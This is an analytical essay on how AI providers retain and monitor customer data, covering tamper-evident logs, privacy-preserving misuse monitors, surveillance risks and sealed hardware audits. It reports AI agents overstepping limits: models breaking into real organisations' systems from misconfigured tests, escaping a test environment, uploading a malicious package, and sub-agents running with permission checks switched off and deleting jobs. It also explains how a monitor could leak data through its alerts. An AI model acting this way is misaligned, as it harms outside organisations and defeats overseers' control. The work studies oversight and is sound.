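Like other access rules, the technical limits restrain individual employees much better than they restrain the company. The access log, which Anthropic calls "tamper-proof", is a good example. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use the more careful term "tamper-evident" for the records they think investigators need, in which a later change would leave a trace. A common way to build such a log is to chain the entries with a hash function, which gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on every earlier entry. If a reviewer opens a bank's conversations on Tuesday and deletes the log entry on Wednesday, every fingerprint from that entry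 onwards comes out differently, and anybody who saved a later one can detect the change. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the method protects against the company itself only if somebody outside holds a copy of the fingerprints.

Anthropic offers eligible organisations two additions that go some way towards this: logs that show when Anthropic staff access their data, and encryption keys that the organisations manage themselves. But a log can only record access, and customers may learn of it after the damage is done. Lutkus, a cybersecurity lawyer, noticed that Anthropic's documentation said it had "instituted" logging of human access, and wondered whether the company had tracked such access before.

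### OpenAI's Safety Retention

OpenAI has a narrower rule for the same problem, called Safety Retention. It applies only after OpenAI has notified a customer that it is withdrawing ZDR for a particular model because of a severe risk. OpenAI may then store content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its policies or the customer's agreement, and people may read that content. The rule does not change how other content is stored. Under a separate arrangement, Private Retention, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, but people do not review it unless the law requires it.

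Under its June rule, Anthropic stored everything from every customer of the covered models and let people read a small part of it. OpenAI's Safety Retention stores much less, from far fewer customers, which is better for most businesses. But it keeps only what looked suspicious at the time. If an attacker asks ten innocent questions before a harmful one, OpenAI may have only the eleventh, without the context to explain it. Advance notice, though fair to honest customers, also warns dishonest ones. OpenAI mainly addresses attacks that unfold over time with a different system, Private Safety Processing, in which software does the reviewing.

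### What stored transcripts can settle

Keeping records helps with detection, and it also helps anyone who later needs to find out what happened, as Anthropic did with its own models in the summer of 2026.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic could check whether Claude had done anything similar because it had kept the transcripts of its tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each one, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open, and Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic reached two of the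 three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

These were Anthropic's own test records, from machines with no access to customer data, so customers' objections to the 30-day rule did not apply to keeping them.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

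The transcripts also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July the company had called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude kept stating that it was in a simulation. Researchers then re-ran the models from chosen points in the stored transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, mostly carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased. Nobody could have run that experiment from an alert that gave only a category and a severity, and some monitors that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

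Ai.rud.is describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this.

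Another failure described in the blog is a stronger reason to store full text. For 11 months, until April 2026, traffic from the outside workers who give feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models during that time. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their alerts, so if Anthropic had saved only alerts, it would have had nothing to review. Because it had kept transcripts, it could run a new classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62, excluding deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

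The test incidents, however, support keeping records for much longer than the 30 days Anthropic asks of its customers. The January incident came to light in August, and the earliest of the other three dated from April. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the records of these incidents.

An investigator may also need the user's words less often than it seems. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was running, how engineers had configured it, and who approved the release. The bank could keep records of all this without storing conversations. To learn what the chatbot told the customer, the investigators would also need the conversation, but in this example the complaint arrives months later, when a system that keeps conversations for 30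 days would no longer have it.

### Why some customers cannot accept it

Anthropic's rules for its reviewers cannot stop someone from stealing stored records or a court from ordering that they be kept past a 30-day limit. In the New York Times copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had never stored their data.

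Keeping records may also create a problem for lawyers and doctors, who are bound by professional secrecy, even before anyone reads them. Lutkus points out that American lawyers must protect privileged information and, under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, understand the risks of the technology they use. Hospitals have similar worries under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Regulated customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They were willing to have a person check a flag only if that person was one of their own staff. Some also dreaded having to notify their own customers and update contracts, as they must when they add a company that stores their data.

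John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, calls the outcry "kind of insane". He told Global Security Mag that companies already log their databases and email, and that anyone with data too sensitive for a 30-day log can run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own machines. He is right that logging is normal security practice, but that doesn't help a bank whose rules forbid the provider's reviewers from seeing the log.

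Palantir pressed Anthropic for guarantees of zero data retention (ZDR) that could not be revoked, Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and Booz Allen barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable models until the new system was ready.

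### When accountability becomes surveillance

Records also change the behaviour of the people they describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) is named for the way organisations rearrange their work to produce records for accountability, and for the side effects that follow. It builds on the computer scientist Philip Agre's account of how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it.

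Their main example is software that monitors office attendance. The employer documents how the software works, partly to justify its decisions to regulators. Employees learn what the software counts, and some swipe their badges at the door and go home. The employer then sets a minimum stay and starts tracking when people leave. Everybody has a reason for what they do, and the employer ends up with more data about its staff.

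Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. 22% said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and 23 respondents described attempts to resist or evade it. One had seen colleagues alter information in bulk to meet their targets and change it back after the audit. 16% said that their organisation had to record things it would rather not.

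The survey gives stronger evidence that records change behaviour than that they do harm. Of the 58 respondents who saw changes in their organisation, 50 thought the changes were good. Most respondents had five years' experience or less, and the questions covered algorithms of all kinds, so the percentages may not apply to chatbot users.

Only 18% of respondents worried that somebody might reuse the records for another purpose, which seems too few. Anthropic has pledged not to use its stored prompts for training or anything else unrelated to safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. But "safety" is a broad term. Anthropic counts distillation as misuse, and catching a rival that is copying its model also protects Anthropic's sales.

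## The case for automated monitoring that releases only limited signals

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic wanted much the same compromise, in which software reads related interactions together while the company's own staff see little or none of the text. OpenAI needed a way to notice attacks spread over many requests without giving up zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic needed something to offer the banks and hospitals that could not accept its 30-day rule.

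Automated monitoring that releases only limited signals is meant to separate two jobs that investigators usually do together. A program can compare requests from forty accounts and detect that they are all variations on one jailbreak. A person at the provider then decides whether to act, and may need to know only what kind of activity it was and how serious. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that safety guardrails can be strong without making routine human access the default.

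Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that security teams have worked from derived indicators for a generation, so he doesn't doubt that the architecture is feasible, but he expects it to be hard to verify. He also thought Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed less about privacy than about who keeps the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor the alert. He made these comments in August, before Anthropic announced its own version, which moved much closer to OpenAI's.

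### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 and began rolling it out in September. Only eligible business and API customers can use it, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reported.

Suppose a thief steals an API key from an insurer that has ZDR, and uses it to plan an attack on another company. Going by OpenAI's preview and its developer documentation, the system would work roughly like this:

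1. The insurer has already set up storage that it controls. OpenAI makes this a condition of combining ZDR with Private Safety Processing, along with other technical and operational requirements.
2. The thief's first request arrives. OpenAI's automated checks examine it on its own, as they do under ordinary ZDR, and find nothing wrong.
3. The model answers. The prompt and response stay in the insurer's encrypted storage, and OpenAI keeps no copy for its staff to review.
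4. As the thief sends more requests, OpenAI's software examines them together. It looks for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. It also looks for a danger with no human culprit, such as an AI agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
5. If the software finds a pattern, it sends out two different messages. OpenAI receives a category and a severity, and the insurer receives the full alert.
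6. OpenAI decides from the category and severity whether to take action, which might mean suspending the key.
7. The insurer investigates using its own records. If it wants to appeal, explain legitimate work or help with an investigation, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

The exception for suspected child abuse images still applies.

The design suits this example well because the insurer is the victim and has both the evidence and a good reason to look at it. The design handles appeals less well. A customer that wants OpenAI to reverse a mistake may have to give up some of the privacy it signed up for, and a law firm may not be free to send the privileged text that would clear it. OpenAI would also see only what the customer chose to send. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of the system, including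 how it would handle false positives.

### Private Retention

With Private Retention, OpenAI uses the same kind of monitoring but stores the content itself and promises that its staff won't look at it. OpenAI used to call this arrangement "Eyes Off", which arguably described it better.

Customers sometimes choose it, but OpenAI can also impose it by withdrawing zero data retention (ZDR) from a customer for a particular model. Unlike Safety Retention, the clause allowing this doesn't require a severe risk.

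OpenAI might not store every request. For its Decisions API, OpenAI states that it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, and that the same policy applies to its Responses API. A sample of ordinary traffic would let the software compare suspicious requests with ordinary ones, but OpenAI would also be storing some text that no person or software had found suspicious.

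OpenAI allows people to review these logs if the law requires it, so it matters who holds the keys. In the storage option that OpenAI described in August, the customer would control them. The developer documentation does not name the key holder for Private Retention, and refers readers to Appendix A of the technical white paper. If OpenAI can obtain the keys without the customer, a court could order it to use them; otherwise, OpenAI would need the customer's help to comply. With customer-held storage, OpenAI has no stored log to open, though a court could still send its order to the customer.

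### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. By late November, Anthropic had opened a beta version to business customers, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*.

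Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of each customer's traffic, so older interactions drop out as new ones come in. Anthropic did not give the window's length in its announcement. The software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen or leaked customer credentials. It sends its flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

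Customers can turn on any of three controls, each of which changes something different:

- Customer storage puts the monitoring data in the customer's own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This takes the data out of Anthropic's custody, but doesn't by itself stop Anthropic's reviewers from looking at something the software has flagged.
- Customer-managed keys let the customer cut off access to the stored data.
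- Fully automated review removes the need for Anthropic's reviewers. On its own, it would leave the data in Anthropic's storage.

A customer that turned on only automated review would be in about the same position as one under OpenAI's Private Retention, while a customer that turned on all three would be close to ZDR with Private Safety Processing. Two companies that both say they use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could therefore have quite different levels of protection. Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, Munish Kumar Sharma, described the fuller version in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

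Customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, The Stack reported, but they can do so under their own retention policies. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage and for every read, write and transfer out.

Anthropic did not say in its announcement what its own staff learn when the software flags something. OpenAI specified that its staff learn a category and a severity. Anthropic wrote only that flags go directly to customers, and it described no procedure for appeals. It presumably receives some signal, since it would otherwise have no grounds for acting against a dishonest customer.

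The table lists each limit and what enforces it, going by the two announcements and OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Limit on the provider | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI: Private Retention | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not hold the stored content | Keys and access settings, which the customer controls | No such limit | Access settings, if the customer chooses its own storage |
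| Its staff cannot open the stored content | Keys | Policy, with an exception for legal duties; key holder not named | Keys, if the customer manages them; otherwise policy |
| Its staff do not read content while software processes it | Policy | Policy | Policy, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Its software keeps no extra copy after monitoring | Policy | No such limit on content in the logs | Policy |
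| Its staff receive only a limited signal | Policy (category and severity) | Policy | Policy; signal not specified |
| It does not widen the definition of misuse | Policy | Policy | Policy |

Hardware enforces none of these limits. Encryption keys protect the stored copy, which a thief or a court would seek first, but the customer has to take nearly everything else on trust.

### What the monitor reads and remembers

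Where the monitoring software runs matters because it has to read unencrypted prompts. In the billing terms for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic warns customers to expect "egress" fees, which cloud companies charge when data leaves their storage for another network or region. So in at least some cases, the data probably travels from the customer's account to a machine elsewhere, where Anthropic's software reads it. The customer's keys protect the data only until it reaches that machine.

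The software also needs some memory because, as Gogia pointed out, no system can detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some representation of what happened earlier. That representation can be kept in the customer's storage, but a provider may also keep data derived from the text. ZDR keeps customer content out of OpenAI's abuse logs, but its wording seems to allow OpenAI to keep classifier results, such as a record that Tuesday's request scored 0.7 for cyberattack risk.

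Google has a smaller kind of memory. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log prompts to its frontier models, and its software turns them into "anonymized shingles". A shingle is a short run of words or characters, and programmers have long found near-copies of documents by cutting them into overlapping shingles. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of shingles from two prompts, a standard measure of their similarity is

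$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

"Summarise the draft settlement for me" and "summarise the draft settlement for us" each contain four three-word shingles. They share three of the five distinct shingles between them, so their similarity is 3/5. A program could calculate this from hashes of the shingles alone, so it could catch an attacker who tries hundreds of small rewordings. It would miss an attacker whose requests had no wording in common. Hashes of short phrases are also not very private, because anyone who has them can hash a guessed phrase and check for a match.

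Where data is stored does not determine who controls the encryption keys. Google keeps these logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days, but does not encrypt them with the customer's keys. OpenAI's August option kept data on OpenAI's machines and protected it with the customer's keys.

### When the customer is the culprit

An alert about a stolen key helps the customer, but an alert about the customer's own conduct mostly tells it that somebody has noticed.

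A small firm might claim to test companies' security but actually break into them. OpenAI would receive an alert reading "cyber, high", the same alert an honest security tester would produce. OpenAI can't read the firm's prompts to see whether the target had agreed to the test, so it would have to either cut the firm off based on the alert alone or ask the firm for an explanation.

The dishonest firm also holds the evidence. It could delete the worst conversations, or edit them before sending them to OpenAI in an appeal. A provider could guard against this with a cryptographic commitment, which neither company mentioned in its announcement. For each interaction $m$, the provider's software would pick a random number $r$ and calculate

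$$c = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is a hash function. The provider would keep $c$, and the customer would store $r$ and $m$. If the customer later shared the conversation, the provider could repeat the calculation and see whether the result matched. The random number stops the provider from using $c$ to test guesses about a short prompt. A commitment can't bring back a deleted conversation, but a customer that could no longer produce matching records would have some explaining to do.

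At present, preventing misuse depends heavily on which customers the provider accepts. Both companies restrict these systems to eligible organisations, and Anthropic warns on the sign-up page for its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* that applying does not guarantee access. A spy or an extortionist would find it easier to open an ordinary account, where the provider keeps logs, or to steal a key from an honest customer, who would want to know about the misuse. Large companies have dishonest employees too, and one of them might work in the team that receives the flags, so a sensible bank would send every flag to two departments.

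For these reasons the objection is weaker against the current products than against the general idea. It would be much stronger if a provider extended the design to consumer chatbots, because the customer and the user are the same person there and the full alert would go to the suspect.

"Private" also describes only what the provider can see. When an employee's conversation triggers a flag, the employer receives the full alert, probably with the text. If a contract-review app used Private Safety Processing and a paralegal's draft settlement triggered an alert, OpenAI's staff would not see the draft, but the app's maker could read all of it.

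### Widening the definition of misuse

Software that searches for cyberattacks can also search for other things. Whoever controls the criteria could add political dissent, leaks to journalists or plans for a rival product. The provider's staff would still receive only a category and a severity, so the surveillance would expand without breaking the privacy promise.

The best-known argument about this kind of monitoring concerned Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to have iPhones check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, against a list of known child abuse images. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo that stayed the same if somebody resized the picture, and attach the result in an encrypted voucher. Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after about 30 matches. It planned to enforce this threshold with secret sharing, in which the phone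 hides a key as the constant term of a polynomial. If the polynomial has 30 coefficients and each matching photo gives Apple one point on the curve, Apple needs 30 points to recover the key and learns nothing about it from fewer. An Apple employee would then check low-resolution copies of the photos before the company reported anyone.

In some respects this design was stronger than either of the 2026 systems, because mathematics rather than policy determined when people could look. But the mathematics did not restrict the list to images of child abuse. Critics feared that a government would make Apple add other pictures, such as protest posters.

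MacRumors' *Apple Privacy Chief Explains 'Built-in' Privacy Protections in Child Safety Features* (2021) reported how Apple's privacy chief, Erik Neuenschwander, responded when asked whether the police could use the system to look for other material. He said that phones would remain encrypted and that Apple still wouldn't hold the key. He argued that scanning on a server would be worse, because a company can more easily change it without users knowing. Apple also promised to list only images supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, and to publish a fingerprint of the list so that users could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's.

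These assurances didn't win over the critics. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 Neuenschwander himself wrote to a campaign group that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

The system never ran, so it provides no evidence that anybody would have widened the list. But the company had a well-developed technical answer to this objection and still eventually came to agree with the objection. Anyone who rejects all scanning, however, has to accept that some harms will go unnoticed. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* argues that online services let offenders operate on a larger scale and enable entirely new online-only harms.

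Neuenschwander's remark about servers applies directly to AI monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own monitoring software, so their customers are in the position he thought less protective. The monitoring criteria may also be easier to widen than those in Apple's system. That system could recognise only copies of listed pictures, and somebody would have had to supply a new picture for each addition. If a monitor is a language model, its operator might need to add only one sentence to its instructions.

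Companies also have commercial reasons to widen the criteria. Anthropic already counts distillation as misuse, and its published list of what the safeguards look for begins with the word "including", so the list may not be complete. A customer that dislikes a change can leave more easily than iPhone owners could, but only if it finds out about the change.

### Replacing promises with checks

People who favour automated monitoring can answer much of this, although the answers require more than OpenAI and Anthropic offered in their announcements.

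A provider could begin by publishing its definitions of each category and severity level. These would help customers dispute flags and would tell attackers little they couldn't guess. Publishing the classifier is riskier, because attackers could privately test prompts against it until one got through. Apple's approach of publishing only a fingerprint avoids this risk but works less well here. Engineers may update a classifier often, and a new fingerprint would not show whether they had fixed a mistake or added a target. An independent reviewer would have to examine the new version.

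Attested monitor code would keep the provider from changing the monitor secretly. The monitor would run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the customer's key service would release the decryption key only to a machine whose measurement matched a version the customer had approved. If the provider changed the monitor, the new version would get no key until the customer approved it. The measurement would have to cover the classifier and any written instructions as well as the program, because otherwise the provider could widen the search by editing a settings file. Hardware would then enforce several limits that now depend on policy.

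Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI's trial of sealed inference uses attested hardware of this kind. If OpenAI also ran its misuse monitor on such hardware, customers could veto new criteria, though OpenAI could refuse to supply its best model to anyone who did.

Customers would also need to know how often the monitor releases information. Suppose each alert contains one of ten categories and one of four severities. There are then 40 possible alerts, so each can carry at most $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits of information. A monitor built to leak data could therefore encode a 128-bit encryption key in 25 alerts, and could leak more through their timing. A provider that receives thousands of alerts from the same customer could learn a good deal, even though each one reveals very little.

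Outsiders should be able to verify the count, and the parts needed to build it already exist. Before releasing anything, the attested monitor would add an entry to a public log and wait for a signed receipt. The entry would give the time, the kind of release and a code that only the customer concerned could recognise, but none of the content. Anybody could count the entries, and each customer could check that its own alerts were there. An independent organisation would have to run the log, because a provider that controlled it could restore an old copy and erase the latest entries.

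Such a count would be complete only if information could leave solely through the monitor. That may be achievable with customer-held storage and keys that only the monitor can use. It would be harder with Private Retention, because the law may require OpenAI to let people read the logs, possibly without going through the monitor. The count would then need a separate line for legal demands. OpenAI discloses this exception to customers in its documentation, but not how often it has used it.

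## The case for letting auditors verify what they cannot see

Outsiders could use a public log of alert counts to learn one fact about a sealed system without seeing anyone's prompts. People who want to use sealed hardware for oversight want outsiders to be able to check many more facts this way, such as whether a model got a certain score on a safety test, whether a filter examined every request, or whether a data centre trained a model it hadn't declared. The auditor could confirm that the provider had followed a rule without seeing user data or model weights.

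Some of these claims are much harder to verify than others. A test score involves one program on one machine, and researchers have already produced such scores inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Verifying a claim about everything a data centre did means accounting for thousands of machines, including any the operator has not disclosed.

### Testing a hidden model with hidden questions

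Like ARC Prize, an auditor of a commercial model usually has to trust the developer not to train on the test questions, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. The auditor could keep the questions from the developer by running the model on its own computers, but few developers will hand over their weights.

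Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Each side has information it wants to keep private, $P$, and requires information from the other, $R$. With $M$ for the model's owner and $E$ for the evaluator, the problem is mutual when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing,$$

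so each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

Besides the weights, an owner may want to hide the model's architecture, its training data, its safeguards and which version is running. The evaluator may need access to several of these. An evaluator needs a version without safeguards to measure the most dangerous things a model can do. It also needs to know which version is running, because the owner has a commercial reason to submit a cautious model for testing and sell a more useful one. The evaluator's questions may be sensitive in their own right if they concern, say, cyberattacks.

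A sealed audit puts both sides' secrets into a TEE that neither side can open. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed one and built a prototype. It works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer can have a TEE compress it and publish a signed statement that the small version came from the full one.
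2. Both sides check the TEE's attestation, then send it their secrets in encrypted form. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code from either side can't tamper with the result.
3. The TEE releases a single overall score. It signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
4. When the developer later offers the model to the public, it runs the model in another TEE, which compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and its score.

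The last step stops a developer from passing the test with one model and selling another. It also gives users some power over the auditor, because someone who receives a harmful answer from a model with an excellent safety score could take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon TEE that had no GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. The sealed model produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The lack of a GPU was the larger factor. The same compressed model cost $2.61 on the same number of processor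 cores outside the TEE, which is 21.7 times the GPU cost, and the TEE then roughly doubled it. The paper's headline figure is the 21.7, which leaves out the TEE. Compression also lowered the general-knowledge score from 58.9% to 51.4%, so the audit tested a somewhat weaker model than a developer would probably sell.

The computing overhead is likely to be the easiest of these problems to fix. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with confidential computing to bring it down to perhaps five times, and Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put it below 5% on the H100. The need to trust the chip's maker is harder to remove. An auditor could repeat the test on several makers' TEEs and rely on the result from whichever maker it trusts, but the weights and questions could leak from each additional TEE.

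### Two trials with real institutions

In 2024 OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, tried a sealed evaluation with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the trusted execution environment (TEE) produced certificates proving that it ran only code both sides had approved, and the evaluation took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, whose weights had been public for years, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. The trial showed that a company and a government could agree on a procedure when no valuable secrets were at risk.

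The trial that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026 tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It used questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, ran the test on a sealed NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, rather than receiving only a score.

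The trial also tried to deal with secret code. Each side wants to read the other's program before giving it access to confidential data, but the program may contain trade secrets. OpenMined's software lets each side black out parts of its code, then checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the TEE. A developer can therefore hide how it arranges its calculations while proving that none of them copies the questions.

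That check didn't cover all of Gemini's code, because some of it used Google's own functions and rewriting it to use only open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google owned the model, hosted it and vouched for the machine. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system that the machine ran. The setup protected AVERI better than a promise of zero data retention (ZDR) protects ARC Prize, but a determined and dishonest Google would still have had ways to read the questions.

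Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the trial is evidence that institutions will accept a sealed audit, but not evidence of what such an audit can find. They also concluded that legal agreements and code review had replaced hardware as the main bottleneck.

### What an auditor loses

A sealed audit answers the questions the auditor thought of beforehand. An auditor with free access can notice an odd reply, try variations on it and change the plan. In a sealed audit, both sides must approve the code again whenever it changes. Bucknall and colleagues give a similar example with training data, in which an auditor who can only ask whether a dataset contains a particular item may find a copyright violation but can't explore the dataset for harmful material.

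Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured part of this loss. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied three resources: how far each probe could see into the model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. "Access" began with the model's final output and extended inward, one internal layer at a time. The value of access depended heavily on the task:

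| The auditor's task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the model's early layers |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer; queries and probe size helped modestly |

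Deeper access did not always help with types of lies that were absent from the probe's training data, but using a larger probe did.

Auditors and developers may therefore be able to bargain. An auditor checking for discrimination could accept less access in return for more queries. To check for lies and manipulation, an auditor needs the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Developers guard these because they may help someone reconstruct the model. A TEE could be particularly useful for this, since a probe could read the activations inside it and release only a verdict. The Llama prototype and the Gemini trial both evaluated the model's answers rather than its activations.

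The results are less informative about open-ended investigation, which a sealed audit restricts most, because Goyal and colleagues chose each task in advance and knew the right answers. But auditors often can't inspect freely anyway. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A sealed test with a signed result looks fairly attractive by comparison, at least for questions that suit it.

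### Putting the checks into a live service

Even a high score measures only the model, and a provider can run a safe model with its filters switched off. Gloria Z argues in an essay for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fellowship that sealed services could also prove how they handle each request.

Apple, Meta and Google already sell or run private AI services. To make their privacy claims credible, they need attestation, public logs of approved software and code that outsiders can examine, and auditors need the same things. Governments could therefore add requirements to systems that customers already want, rather than make companies build an inspection system from nothing. For this reason, Gloria Z rejects the idea that people must give up privacy for safety.

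An approved program in a TEE could carry several kinds of check:

- It could pass every input through a safety classifier before the model sees it. If the classifier flagged something, a second sealed system could decide what to do, under privacy rules of its own.
- It could refuse certain requests unless they carried a signature from an authorisation service. An outside identity checker could use a zero-knowledge proof to confirm that a user is an adult without revealing who the user is.
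- It could record which model ran and how much computation it used, and add a summary to a tamper-evident log at regular intervals.

The auditor would review this program once, then request a fresh attestation from each machine. If the program cannot bypass the filter, and the measurement covers every setting that could allow a bypass, a matching measurement is good evidence that the filter examined everything the machine handled. Gloria Z suggests that auditors outside government could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

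*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to prove that an open-source safety filter, or guardrail, ran when an AI agent produced a particular response. The guardrail and the agent run together inside a TEE, which signs a document containing the software's measurement and a hash of the input and response. Anyone who has the input and response can check the proof by recalculating the hash and comparing the measurement with the published code. As with any attestation, this doesn't establish that the guardrail works well.

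Sealing the program doesn't by itself protect the log or force every request through the filter. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that a confidential virtual machine doesn't restrict its own network traffic, and that the TEE doesn't protect anything the machine writes to disk. TEEs also don't guarantee that a service stays available, so a host can switch the service off. A useful audit log therefore needs encryption, integrity checks and copies on computers that the host doesn't control. The auditor also has to review the program's network rules, since a second connection to the model would let requests bypass the filter.

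### One machine and the rest of the data centre

A more serious problem, which Gloria Z calls "the gaping hole in this plan", is that an attestation describes only one virtual machine. The hypervisor that started it can start another beside it with a different model and no filter or log, and neither machine can detect the other. The auditor would receive valid reports from the first machine and none from the second.

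This hardly matters for privacy, because a user's phone sends a prompt only to a machine that it has checked. But a provider with something to hide will use a machine that nobody checks, and so will a dishonest customer if the provider cooperates. Oversight therefore requires a guarantee about every machine, while the commercial demand that Gloria Z relies on pays only for a guarantee about the machine that handles one person's data.

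The gap matters most to an agreement that limits the training of powerful models, because a small hidden share of a large data centre is a lot of computing. Gloria Z imagines a centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, whose operator diverts 1% of the capacity:

$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 10^{15} = 10^{17}\ \text{operations a second}$$

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}.$$

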